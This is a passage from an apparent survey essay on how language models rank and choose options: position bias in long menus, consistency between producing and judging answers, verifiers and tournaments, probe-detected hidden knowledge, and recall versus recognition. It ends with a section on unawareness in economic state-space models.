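The lower chance of guessing correctly from a longer list explains little of the drop in Llama's accuracy. If Llama guessed whenever it did not know, its scores imply that it knew the answer 94 percent of the time with five candidates and 62 percent with 160. But some decline is unavoidable, because every added candidate is another chance for error. If Llama's errors with five candidates came from independent comparisons with the four wrong ones, its accuracy with 159 wrong candidates would be only about 15 percent. It did far better than that, so the decline alone does not show that long lists impair a model's judgement.

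The effect of position is better evidence. With 160 possible diagnoses, the three models in the table other than GPT-5.4 made between 46 and 81 percent of their choices from the first fifth of the list, even though correct answers were spread evenly through it. The same bias appeared when the numbering ran backwards, so the models were not just favouring low numbers. Lin and colleagues also kept the wrong candidates fixed and moved the correct one. The later the correct one appeared, the less often it overtook the wrong candidate that ranked first in its absence.

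Longer prompts could have caused some of the decline. In a test of this, adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to some prompts, but no more candidates, hardly changed Llama's accuracy on passages but lowered it by 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points on diagnoses.

To see how the preference itself changed, they computed a margin,

$$s_{\text{correct}} - \max_{j} s_j,$$

where $s$ is the log-probability that the model answers with a candidate's number and $j$ runs over the wrong candidates. The margin shrank as menus grew, and for Llama and Phi it became negative. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to falling confidence in the correct answer, but a fall is partly built in, because all the candidates share a total probability of one. They do not claim to have found the cause inside the model.

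### Wrong choices from short menus

Choosing among even five options can be hard if they differ in subtle ways. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* with problems from economics. In one, the members of two groups rank each other, with ties allowed, and someone has to pair them up. A matching is *weakly stable* if no two people would both strictly prefer each other to their current partners. It is *super stable* if no two people who aren't paired together both like each other at least as much as their current partners. If Ann and Bob each find the other exactly as good as their current partner, the matching may be weakly stable but cannot be super stable.

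Four models received a named property, its definition and four or five finished solutions to choose from. They often chose wrongly even when one of the solutions was valid, though GPT-5.2 did much better than the rest. Nearly all the wrong choices had a weaker version of the required property, such as weak stability when the prompt specified a stronger kind. The models therefore recognised the right family of solutions rather than guessing, but missed the distinction that the question depended on.

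Some menus contained no valid solution, so "none of the above" was the right answer. GPT-5.2 chose it in 61 percent of these cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59 percent, the open model gpt-oss-120b in 56 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3 percent. None of them chose it when a valid solution was present. A model's first choice from a menu may therefore fail the criterion, and a separate yes/no question about that choice is an easy way to check.

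### Who wrote the option

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied choices in which no answer is simply correct. They took 307 two-option moral dilemmas and added two options to each, a compromise and one that reframed the conflict. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Fifteen language models then chose among the four options, which the researchers shuffled and presented with five prompt wordings. Five people also judged each dilemma.

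| Who chose | Chose an added option written by people | Chose an added option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Open models | 34.5% | 75.1% |

The models chose the added options less often than the 50 percent expected by chance when people had written them, and far more often than that when GPT-5 had. The gap was about as large for models other than GPT-5, so it was not just GPT-5 favouring its own work.

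Choi and colleagues warn that the comparison is descriptive, not causal. No dilemma had both a human-written and a GPT-5-written pair of added options, so the two groups of dilemmas may differ in other ways. The steady human rates make it less likely that GPT-5 was just given the dilemmas where a third way is more attractive, but models and people may respond differently to the same dilemma. A causal test would need both pairs for every dilemma.

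### Should judging agree with producing?

If a model seldom produces an option, one might expect it to rank the option low as well. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, treat a mismatch between the two as an inconsistency and measure it across many candidate answers. Each candidate $y$ gets a score for production and a score for judgement:

$$\ell_G(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{1 - P(y \mid \text{question})}, \qquad \ell_V(y) = \log \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{is } y \text{ correct?})}{P(\text{No} \mid \text{is } y \text{ correct?})}.$$

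When an answer has several tokens, the first score uses only the first token. Agreement is measured as the correlation between the two scores over all candidates.

Mismatches occur in both directions. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". It made "fruit" the most likely word after "Olives are a kind of", yet answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. On such category questions, the correlation between its scores for producing an answer and for accepting it was 0.76. Among correct answers alone it was 0.55, because part of the overall correlation came from both scores tending to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

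The RankAlign method trains the judge to match the producer. It takes two candidates, $w$ and $l$, where the model is more likely to produce $w$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P(\text{Yes} \mid w) - \log P(\text{Yes} \mid l)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences count. This makes the model readier to say yes to $w$ than to $l$. The correlation on category questions rose to 0.94. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it also rose, but the share of correct answers that Gemma accepted fell from 63.7 to 39.8 percent.

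Training a model's judgements to agree with its proposals helps only if the proposals are a good standard. In the slow report example, this training would do harm. The model proposes a larger server 3,000 times as often as an index, so training it to rank options by how often it proposes them would push the index to the bottom of the ranking.

The follow-up paper *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's raw scores for generating an answer and for judging it need not agree. A good model asked to name a noble gas will say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though it will accept any of the seven when judging answers.

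Their correction starts from an idealised speaker who is unsure which answers are correct. Let $p_V$ be the speaker's probability that $y$ is correct, and $a$ the average chance of picking $y$ when the speaker believes it is correct. Asked for a correct answer, the speaker says $y$ with probability $p_G = p_V\,a$. Asked for a wrong answer, the speaker says it with probability $p_{G'} = (1-p_V)\,b$, where $b$ is the chance of picking $y$ when the speaker believes it is wrong. Dividing one by the other gives

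$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}} \cdot \frac{b}{a}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, judgement should track $\log p_G - \log p_{G'}$ rather than $p_G$ alone. Suppose the speaker is 99 percent sure that helium and oganesson are both noble gases, and that $a$ and $b$ are both 0.4 for helium and both 0.001 for oganesson. The speaker then says "helium" 400 times as often as "oganesson", but $p_G$ is 99 times $p_{G'}$ for both gases. Similarly, a low probability of proposing an index could just mean that the model seldom mentions indexes.

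It is hard to check whether $a$ and $b$ are equal in a real model, and the formula treats answers as right or wrong, while repairs can be better or worse. Still, some of the apparent disagreement disappeared when the researchers corrected for how common an answer is. On a test of following detailed instructions, subtracting the log-probability the model gives the answer without a prompt raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.44. On a programming test, the same correction lowered it from 0.34 to 0.22, but subtracting the log-probability of $y$ as a wrong answer raised it to 0.39.

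The FLORA training method mainly teaches the producer to follow the judge, using corrected scores. It also trains the judge on labeled answers, and the judge's accuracy held steady or improved in every setting. The study ranks fixed sets of answers, so it does not show that the model's most likely answer improves.

### Splitting, shuffling and checking

A developer can split a long list of options into groups so that the model compares fewer at a time. The model picks a winner from each group, the winners form new groups, and the process repeats until one option is left. With Llama-3.1-8B and 160 passages, Lin and colleagues used this method to raise accuracy from 57.5 to 71.0 percent. It took 42 calls to the model per question, the number required for groups of five (32 + 7 + 2 + 1). But an option eliminated in the first round cannot return.

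One way to reduce the advantage of early positions is to shuffle the whole menu several times, have the model choose from each ordering, and then have it choose among the winners. Lin and colleagues report 76.5 percent for this method, which takes about six calls per question. But a repeat with five random seeds averaged only 54.4 percent on the same model, task and menu size, below the 57.5 percent for a single pass. The paper does not explain the difference, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

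The random pairings in a knock-out tournament could also affect which candidate wins. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) tried five random draws per problem, and GPT-5.2's accuracy on competition mathematics varied only between 80.7 and 84.0 percent. Most of those problems had several correct candidates, so one unlucky pairing seldom eliminated them all. But one unlucky pairing could eliminate a single index among many other repairs.

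These methods reorganise the model's comparisons but still depend on its judgement. A direct test avoids that dependence, such as a program that builds the index on a copy of the database and times the report. When no direct test exists, a trained verifier can help. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), the task was to choose a correct answer from 32 attempts at an arithmetic puzzle, of which at least one was right and at least one was wrong. Taking the most common answer failed in 24.7 percent of cases, while a trained verifier failed in 3.1 percent.

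A verifier from another developer may be fairer, because Nie and colleagues found that models overrate their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. Combining several checks reduced this bias. Their most selective method required two models to approve an answer at every stage, but only 40 percent of the approved answers were correct. Stricter checking did not reliably help. When they increased the repetitions in OpenAI's o3 pipeline from three to five, the share of approved answers that were correct fell from 31 to 26 percent, and the share of correct answers that were approved fell from 34 to 25 percent.

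Repeated judgements are also prone to the same mistakes, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a majority vote over nine calls accepts it 73 percent of the time.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) notes that a strong verifier may succeed by solving the question itself and picking the matching candidate, rather than by comparing the candidates. If it does equally well when asked the same question without the candidates, that suggests seeing them didn't help.

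### When more samples make the choice worse

Many systems sample answers from a model and then have a model choose among them. The final answer is right only if the better option is in the pool and the model picks it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{in the pool}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{in the pool}).$$

The first factor is therefore an upper limit on the success of any method that only selects, as *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) stresses. Drawing more samples raises this limit, but it also adds more wrong options and can lower the second factor.

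Suppose an option has a 0.05 probability of appearing in each answer. A hundred answers will include it at least once 99.4 percent of the time, so more sampling barely raises the chance of finding it. If sampling 10,000 answers increases the number of distinct options from 5 to 160, and the model's choices get worse as Llama's did on passages, overall success falls from 95 to 62 percent.

The index has a probability of only 0.0002, so the same deterioration would be worth accepting. Going from 1,000 to 15,000 answers raises the chance that the pool contains the index from 18 to 95 percent, and overall success from 17 to 59 percent. The developer should merge duplicates before the model chooses, and stop sampling once new answers mostly add new mistakes.

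Filtering the answers first may not help with an option this rare, because more wrong answers than right ones can pass the filter. Wrong answers can also outnumber right ones among the hits an evaluator counts.

### A mistake or a different criterion

A model can have a good reason to rank the index last. The database has to update the index with every new order, which makes recording orders slower. For a shop that records thousands of orders a minute, that could matter more than a faster report. If the employee asked only about the report, the index still counts as an option the model ranked low, but the employee needs to state the criterion more clearly and may not need a better judge.

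Asking the model how long the report would take after each repair can separate the two cases. If the model predicts that the index would cut the time to a tenth of a second but still ranks the index last, it is applying some other criterion. If it predicts no improvement, it has misjudged the index, and a timed test can show the error.

Hosseini and colleagues looked for the same distinction in the models' reasoning. They asked the models for the "most preferred" solution without naming a property, then had another model judge which property each model's reasoning favored. When dividing up objects, the models tended to pick the solution with the best total outcome, which is a defensible standard. But they often chose a solution that lacked the property their reasoning appeared to favor, which is a mistake by their own standard. The method depends on how well the judge reads the reasoning,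 and in one setting different judges disagreed.

The models' preference for GPT-5's moral alternatives may also be defensible. When Choi and colleagues compared alternatives written for the same dilemmas, GPT-5's compromises won 58.0 percent of their comparisons and human-written ones won 29.3 percent. Expert evaluators also rated GPT-5's compromises higher for balancing the competing aims. The models could have preferred them for that balance or for a writing style they share with GPT-5. Having one writer restate every option in the same style, without changing its content, would help distinguish these explanations.

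## Answers the model recognises but does not produce

A model that almost never proposes an index may still rank it first on a list. Three studies tested whether the same models could produce and recognise correct answers to factual questions. All three found correct answers that the models often failed to give, even though the models, or classifiers applied to their internal states, could tell them from wrong ones. How often this happens depends heavily on the test.

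### Right answers missing from a thousand samples

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label, because such answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and had another language model mark each one right or wrong.

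They then compared several ways of scoring the answers. If $A$ is the set of right candidates for a question $q$, $B$ the set of wrong ones and $S$ a score, then

$$K(q; S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,b)]$$

is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. A tie counts as a failure, and $K = 1$ means that every right answer beats every wrong one.

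The simplest score is the probability that the model produces the answer. Another is the probability that the model outputs "correct" when given the question and the answer and asked to judge the answer. The researchers also trained a *probe*, a linear classifier that uses the model's hidden state (the numbers it has computed after processing a question and a candidate answer) to estimate the chance that the answer is right.

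One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW has an engine with the same name. Gemma's candidate answers scored as follows.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
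| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the candidates by how likely Gemma is to produce them puts "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" above none, so only three of the eight pairs are in the right order. Gemma's own judgement of the candidates does better but does not separate "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, though it scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". Its highest score is below 0.5, so a yes/no test with that cut-off would have rejected all six candidates.

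"Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 answers, but "Volvo" also counts as correct and, with a probability of 0.012, should appear about twelve times. If both names express the same option, Gemma does occasionally produce it.

For 56 percent of the questions, by contrast, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer to the candidates, and the probe scored it above every wrong candidate in 9 percent of all questions, or roughly one in six of those where sampling had failed. The figure falls to 7.2 percent of all questions if we count only cases where the right answer also had a probability below 1 percent according to the model's own token probabilities. (An answer with a probability of up to about 0.3 percent could plausibly be missed in all 1,000 samples.) Luck explains little of the probe's success, at least on the questions about spouses, because the published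 counts imply an average of more than 200 different candidates for each of them.

Gekhman and colleagues say a model has *hidden knowledge* when a score based on its internal state ranks answers better than any score based on its outputs. Their internal score, which came from a probe, had the highest average $K$ for every model and every type of question. Its relative lead over the best output-based score averaged 40 percent, and was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

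### Right answers that get sampled but not picked

The same study measured how often each way of choosing an answer gets the question right, averaged over the three models.

| How the final answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pick from the 1,000 samples | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
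| Oracle, which picks a right answer whenever the samples contain one | 44.3% |

Adding the right answer raised the probe's accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. Sampling more from the same model would take a lot of compute to get that improvement, since these answers had not appeared once in 1,000 attempts. A list of candidates from another source might achieve it with little compute. The benefit varied a lot between models. Mistral gained 11.9 points and Gemma only 3.9, although Gemma had the largest gap between internal and external scores.

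The samples contained a right answer for 44.3 percent of questions, which is the oracle's score. The probe picked a right answer for only 23.7 percent, so for the other 20.6 percent it ranked a wrong answer above a right one that the model had produced. This failure was more than twice as common as cases where the probe recognised a right answer that the samples did not contain. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the right answers the probe missed were guesses. A model that names dozens of record labels over 1,000 attempts will sometimes name the right one without any information that favours it.

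Rare sampling and low rank can therefore each occur without the other, though they often occur together. The probe ranked a wrong answer first in 68 percent of the questions, even though every list included a right one.

### The probe and the model's own judgement

An option is low-ranked if the model ranks it low, even if the probe ranks it high. Researchers trained the probe on labelled examples, and the model does not use it in normal operation. An employee who lists four repairs for the model to rank therefore gets the model's judgement, which may be worse than the probe's.

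Gekhman and colleagues tried to train the probe without teaching it the facts. They used 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, and filtered out overlaps with the test questions. For each question, they paired the right answer with a wrong answer sampled from the same model at a high temperature. The probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like, whatever the question.

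A probe may pick out right answers by their surface features. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe choosing among four sampled answers per question picked a right one for 34 of 39 questions. A selector that used only visible features, such as length and whether the answer had a final line, succeeded on 35. Most groups of four included an answer with no readable result, and avoiding that answer was often enough to pick a right one. The short names in *Inside-Out* offer fewer such clues, but a name from a database may still look different from the names a model produces while guessing. Adding a wrong name to each list, equally specific and also never sampled by the model, would test for this.

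*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) questions whether researchers need to look inside the model. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had to say whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, although only half the conclusions were valid. A probe scored the valid conclusion higher than the invalid one in 96 percent of pairs, but the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" did so in 89 percent. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe ranked pairs better than the logits did by less than one percentage point.

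A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ compares scores within a question, and adding the same amount to every score does not change it. The model's own judgement was the best of the paper's output-based scores for every model and type of question, so asking the model to check an answer could recover part of what the probe recovered. The 9 percent figure, however, is for the probe, so it does not measure the share of missing answers that the models would have chosen themselves.

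### Stored facts that a plain question does not bring out

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, relied only on what models write, which let them include commercial models. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten tasks per fact.

One fact is that bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. The tasks fall into three groups.

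- *Encoding*: the model sees the original passage up to the bassist's name and has to complete it, or sees the passage followed by a question about the name.
- *Recall*: without the passage, the model has to name the bassist (a direct question) or, given the bassist, the band (a reverse question). Each question comes in two wordings.
- *Recognition*: the same four questions, now with four answers to choose from.

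The researchers sampled eight answers per task, and a model passed a task if more than half of the gradable answers were right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without reasoning first, and as recalled only if it passes all four recall tasks.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled either way |
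|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The three recall columns cover only encoded facts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts. Larger Gemma models had encoded far more facts than smaller ones, but did not produce many of the additional facts when asked a plain question.

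The difference between the two pass marks accounts for some of this gap. A model that passed each task independently with a probability of 0.9 would pass at least one of two tasks 99 percent of the time, but all of four tasks only 66 percent of the time. Real results on related questions are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. A fact also counts as not recalled if the model answers the direct questions every time but the reverse ones only half the time. In the larger models, 40 to 50 percent of recall failures involved only the reverse questions. Such an answer is unreliable, but far less rare than the index.

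The encoding tasks also require the model to *produce* the answer. They show that a helpful passage can make an answer likely when the question alone does not, much as descriptions of buyers did for the drill brand Craftsman. Failures were concentrated where the question gave the least help. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3 percent of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6 percent in the second.

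GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts on direct questions and 74 percent on reverse ones. Researchers have known this weakness for some years as the *reversal curse*, and one explanation was that models store the link between two names in only one direction. But on multiple-choice tasks, which test recognition by offering four answers, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

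Blind guessing cannot explain this result. A model that guessed afresh each time would get more than half of eight answers right on only 2.7 percent of questions, and the researchers moved the right answer around so that a preference for one position would not help. A more serious problem is that the model could rule out some wrong choices. In the published example, the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four choices. A model that rules it out and then always picks the same remaining name has a one in three chance of passing without knowing the answer. If reverse questions often come with choices that are easier to rule out, their answers could seem easier to recognise for that reason. Giving both kinds of question equally plausible wrong answers, and checking their plausibility with people who do not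 know the facts, would help test this explanation.

### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Models trained to reason before answering used reasoning to recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall directly, and at most 20 percent of those they had not encoded. This is surprising at first, because recalling a fact such as a bassist's name involves no steps to work through.

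Calderon and colleagues consider three ways reasoning could help a model answer correctly. It could make answers more varied, so that a right one turns up by chance, let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it retrieve a fact it has stored. The first explanation does not fit the models trained to reason, whose answers became more consistently right. It does fit the Gemma models, which were not trained to reason and did so only when prompted. They became more likely to give at least one right answer in eight attempts but less likely to be right nearly every time. Retrieval is the simplest explanation for the rest, although inference would also work better for encoded facts if models tend to store related facts together.

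In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps models recall facts by switching it on and off in the same models. Reasoning raised pass@k on two sets of simple factual questions, in some cases nearly doubling it. They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation that extra tokens allow.

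Filler never matched real reasoning, so the content matters too. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. However, the model can invent such facts, and reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

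The reasoning also often listed candidate answers. This may turn recall into recognition, because the model can compare names once it has written them down. Something similar could happen with the slow report if the model lists the usual causes of slow queries before recommending a fix.

More reasoning does not always help. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, raised the reasoning effort of several commercial models from low to medium and found almost no change in how often they produced the right fact. GPT-5.4 stayed at 45 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 65 to 64. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from the first stretch of reasoning. The facts tested also differed. Many in this study were lottery numbers and basketball scores, and few related facts would help a model recall a particular lottery number. The kind of reasoning probably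 matters too. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default, but that reinforcement learning can improve it.

People have similar experiences. Psychologists distinguish recalling a name from recognising it on a list, and since the 1960s they have studied the *tip-of-the-tongue* state, in which someone is sure of knowing a word but cannot produce it. Thinking about related things often brings the word back. People can also often predict that they will recognise an answer they cannot recall. Calderon and colleagues draw these parallels without claiming that the underlying processes are alike. In language models, the difference also has a mechanical cause. A yes/no judgement needs one suitable token, while a name may need several in a row, and an early wrong token can spoil the answer.

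### Judging comes before producing

Davidson and colleagues studied how the difference arises in training. To control what the models had seen, they invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences and tested them after every pass through the data. In production tests, the models had to name the cure. In judging tests, they were given a possible cure and asked either whether it was correct or whether it was incorrect, so that a habit of saying yes would not help.

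In every model, judging improved before production, so for a period the model could judge the new facts well above chance but produce hardly any of them. When the researchers then continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, production of the invented facts collapsed, while judging declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. A model may therefore recognise an answer it never gives because the fact appeared too rarely in training, or because later training displaced it. Either could explain some of the answers that only the probe found in *Inside-Out*, though checking this would require those models' training data.

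In a third experiment, the researchers rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer, without indicating that the old one had become false. The models soon produced only the new answer, but accepted both when asked to judge them. Here, the answer that the models recognise but no longer produce is the outdated one. Acceptance of a rare answer is therefore weak evidence that it is better than the usual one, and the evaluator still needs a criterion from outside the model.

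The researchers also tested commercial models on stock index closing values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. In the judging task, half of the proposed values were true and half were slightly altered. The models judged values correctly far more often than they produced correct ones, but the published gap does not correct for guessing. If a model knows a share $k$ of the facts and guesses on the rest, its judging accuracy is $J = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2J - 1$. The last column applies this formula to the published averages.

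| Model | Produces the fact | Judges correctly | Share known, after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

The gap between recognising and producing answers nearly disappears on average, but the average hides differences between facts. Models can both produce and judge the best-covered facts and can do neither with the most obscure, so a real gap can appear only for facts in between. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score half of the time, accepted 80 percent of true scores and rejected 88 percent of false ones. Subtracting the 12 percent of false scores it accepted from the 80 percent gives a corrected share of 68 percent, well above the 50 percent it produced. This may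 still overstate what the model knows, because a rough memory of a game is enough to reject some false scores but not to produce the exact one.

### From facts to plans

All three studies used short answers that are either right or wrong. A database repair or a company strategy can be better or worse, can be worded in many ways, and may not appear in any single training document. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of generation-verification gap.

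A *factual* gap concerns information that a model must have stored. A *computational* gap arises because checking a solution can take less work than finding one, as with a sudoku. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems are inherently easier to check than to solve. An *aesthetic* gap occurs when a model can prefer a better poem but cannot write it. This gap is the hardest to measure because there is no agreed right answer.

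Judging whether an index is the better option is partly a matter of working out its effects. A model that has read that the database scans millions of rows can infer that a sorted lookup would be faster, even if it has never stored the advice for this case. Recognition might therefore be more common here than for facts, where a model that has not stored the answer has little to go on. Recognition could easily be less common for a company's strategy, since working out the consequences of a strategy may be as hard as thinking of it.

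Earlier results also vary. Davidson and colleagues cite one study that found no gap on Natural Questions, a common set of factual questions, and another, on a different kind of task, in which models were better at producing answers than at judging them. They suggest that the model in the first study had seen those facts often enough to do both. We therefore can't use the 9 percent from *Inside-Out* to estimate how often a model would choose a good repair that it never suggests.

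Recognition is also useful only if the option is supplied. A researcher who already knows the right answer can add it to a list. But the employee may never have heard of an index, and would then have to learn of it from a manual, a colleague or a different model.

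## Comparison with unawareness in economics

Economists define unawareness by what an agent can conceive, whereas the three senses used so far concern what a system outputs and how a model ranks options. An employee who has never heard of a database index is unaware of it in the economists' sense. It is less clear that a language model can be unaware of something in that sense.

Schipper compares unawareness with two milder kinds of ignorance. Under *risk*, a decision maker can list every relevant event that might happen and give each a probability. Under *ambiguity*, the list is complete but the probabilities are hard to judge. Under unawareness, the list is incomplete. Suppose a lawsuit would reduce the value of a firm's shares from $100 to $80 each. The owner, who wonders whether the lawsuit will happen, lacks information about it. A buyer who has never thought about lawsuits has no conception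 of it, and so has no probability to revise.

### Why a standard model leaves no room for it

Economists usually describe uncertainty with a set $S$ of *states*, which are the different ways things might be. An *event*, such as "there will be a lawsuit", is the set of states in which it is true. For an event $E$, let $K(E)$ be the states in which the agent knows $E$, $U(E)$ the states in which the agent is unaware of $E$, and $\neg E$ the states outside $E$. Four conditions on $K$ and $U$ look reasonable.

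- *Plausibility*: an agent who is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that they do not know it.
- *KU-introspection*: an agent never knows that they are unaware of a particular event.
- *AU-reflection*: an agent who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- *Necessitation*: an agent always knows whatever is true in every state.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that such conditions rule out unawareness altogether. Schipper's version of the proof takes one line:

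$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(S) = \emptyset.$$

Suppose the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. By AU-reflection, the buyer is also unaware of the event $U(E)$, "the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit". Plausibility then implies that the buyer does not know that they do not know $U(E)$. But by KU-introspection the buyer never knows $U(E)$, so "the buyer does not know $U(E)$" is true in every state, and by necessitation the buyer knows it. This is a contradiction, so the buyer cannot be unaware of the lawsuit.

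Dekel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a Sherlock Holmes story. A dog would bark at a human intruder, and a cat would howl at an intruding dog. On a silent night, Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson does not think about what the silence means, and still considers it possible that a human came, that a dog came, or that nobody did. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it, so he seems unaware of that possibility. But he is unaware of it only on silent nights, so in the model "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same set of states as "nobody came". Watson is aware of that event, and is therefore aware of his own unawareness, which violates AU-reflection.

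Unawareness is hard to represent in a standard state-space model, partly because the model defines a fact only by the set of states in which it is true. "There will be a lawsuit or there won't" and "it will rain or it won't" are both true in every state, so they count as the same fact. But someone who has never thought of lawsuits knows only the second.

Two later papers dispute what the result proves. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) argues that an agent with real gaps in awareness violates necessitation, so economists cannot use necessitation to reject the standard model. Dekel and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, since they also derive the impossibility from a weaker requirement, that someone aware of a proposition knows at least one tautology about it. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) distinguishes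 three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may fail for only one of them. The four conditions do contradict each other, but this matters only for a notion of unawareness that requires all four.

### Models with more than one vocabulary

One solution is to attach to each state a list of the statements the agent is aware of, as the computer scientists Fagin and Halpern did in 1988. The agent explicitly knows a statement only if it is on the list and holds in every state the agent considers possible. If it holds in all those states but is not on the list, the agent's knowledge of it is "implicit". Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret, because it is like saying that Isaac Newton knew the theory of relativity without being aware of it. Another model starts from yes-or-no questions and defines awareness as the set of questions the agent has in mind.

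*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several state spaces with different vocabularies. Suppose the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit but has thought of an innovation that would add $20 to the value of each share, and the owner has not thought of the innovation. The largest space describes both events, two smaller ones describe one each, and the smallest describes neither. The buyer reasons in the space that describes only the innovation, where "there will be a lawsuit" is neither true nor false.

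This blocks the last step of the proof, because "the buyer does not know $U(E)$" is now true only in states whose vocabulary includes the lawsuit. A buyer whose vocabulary lacks the lawsuit does not know that the true state is one of those states.

### Unaware of an event or certain it will not happen

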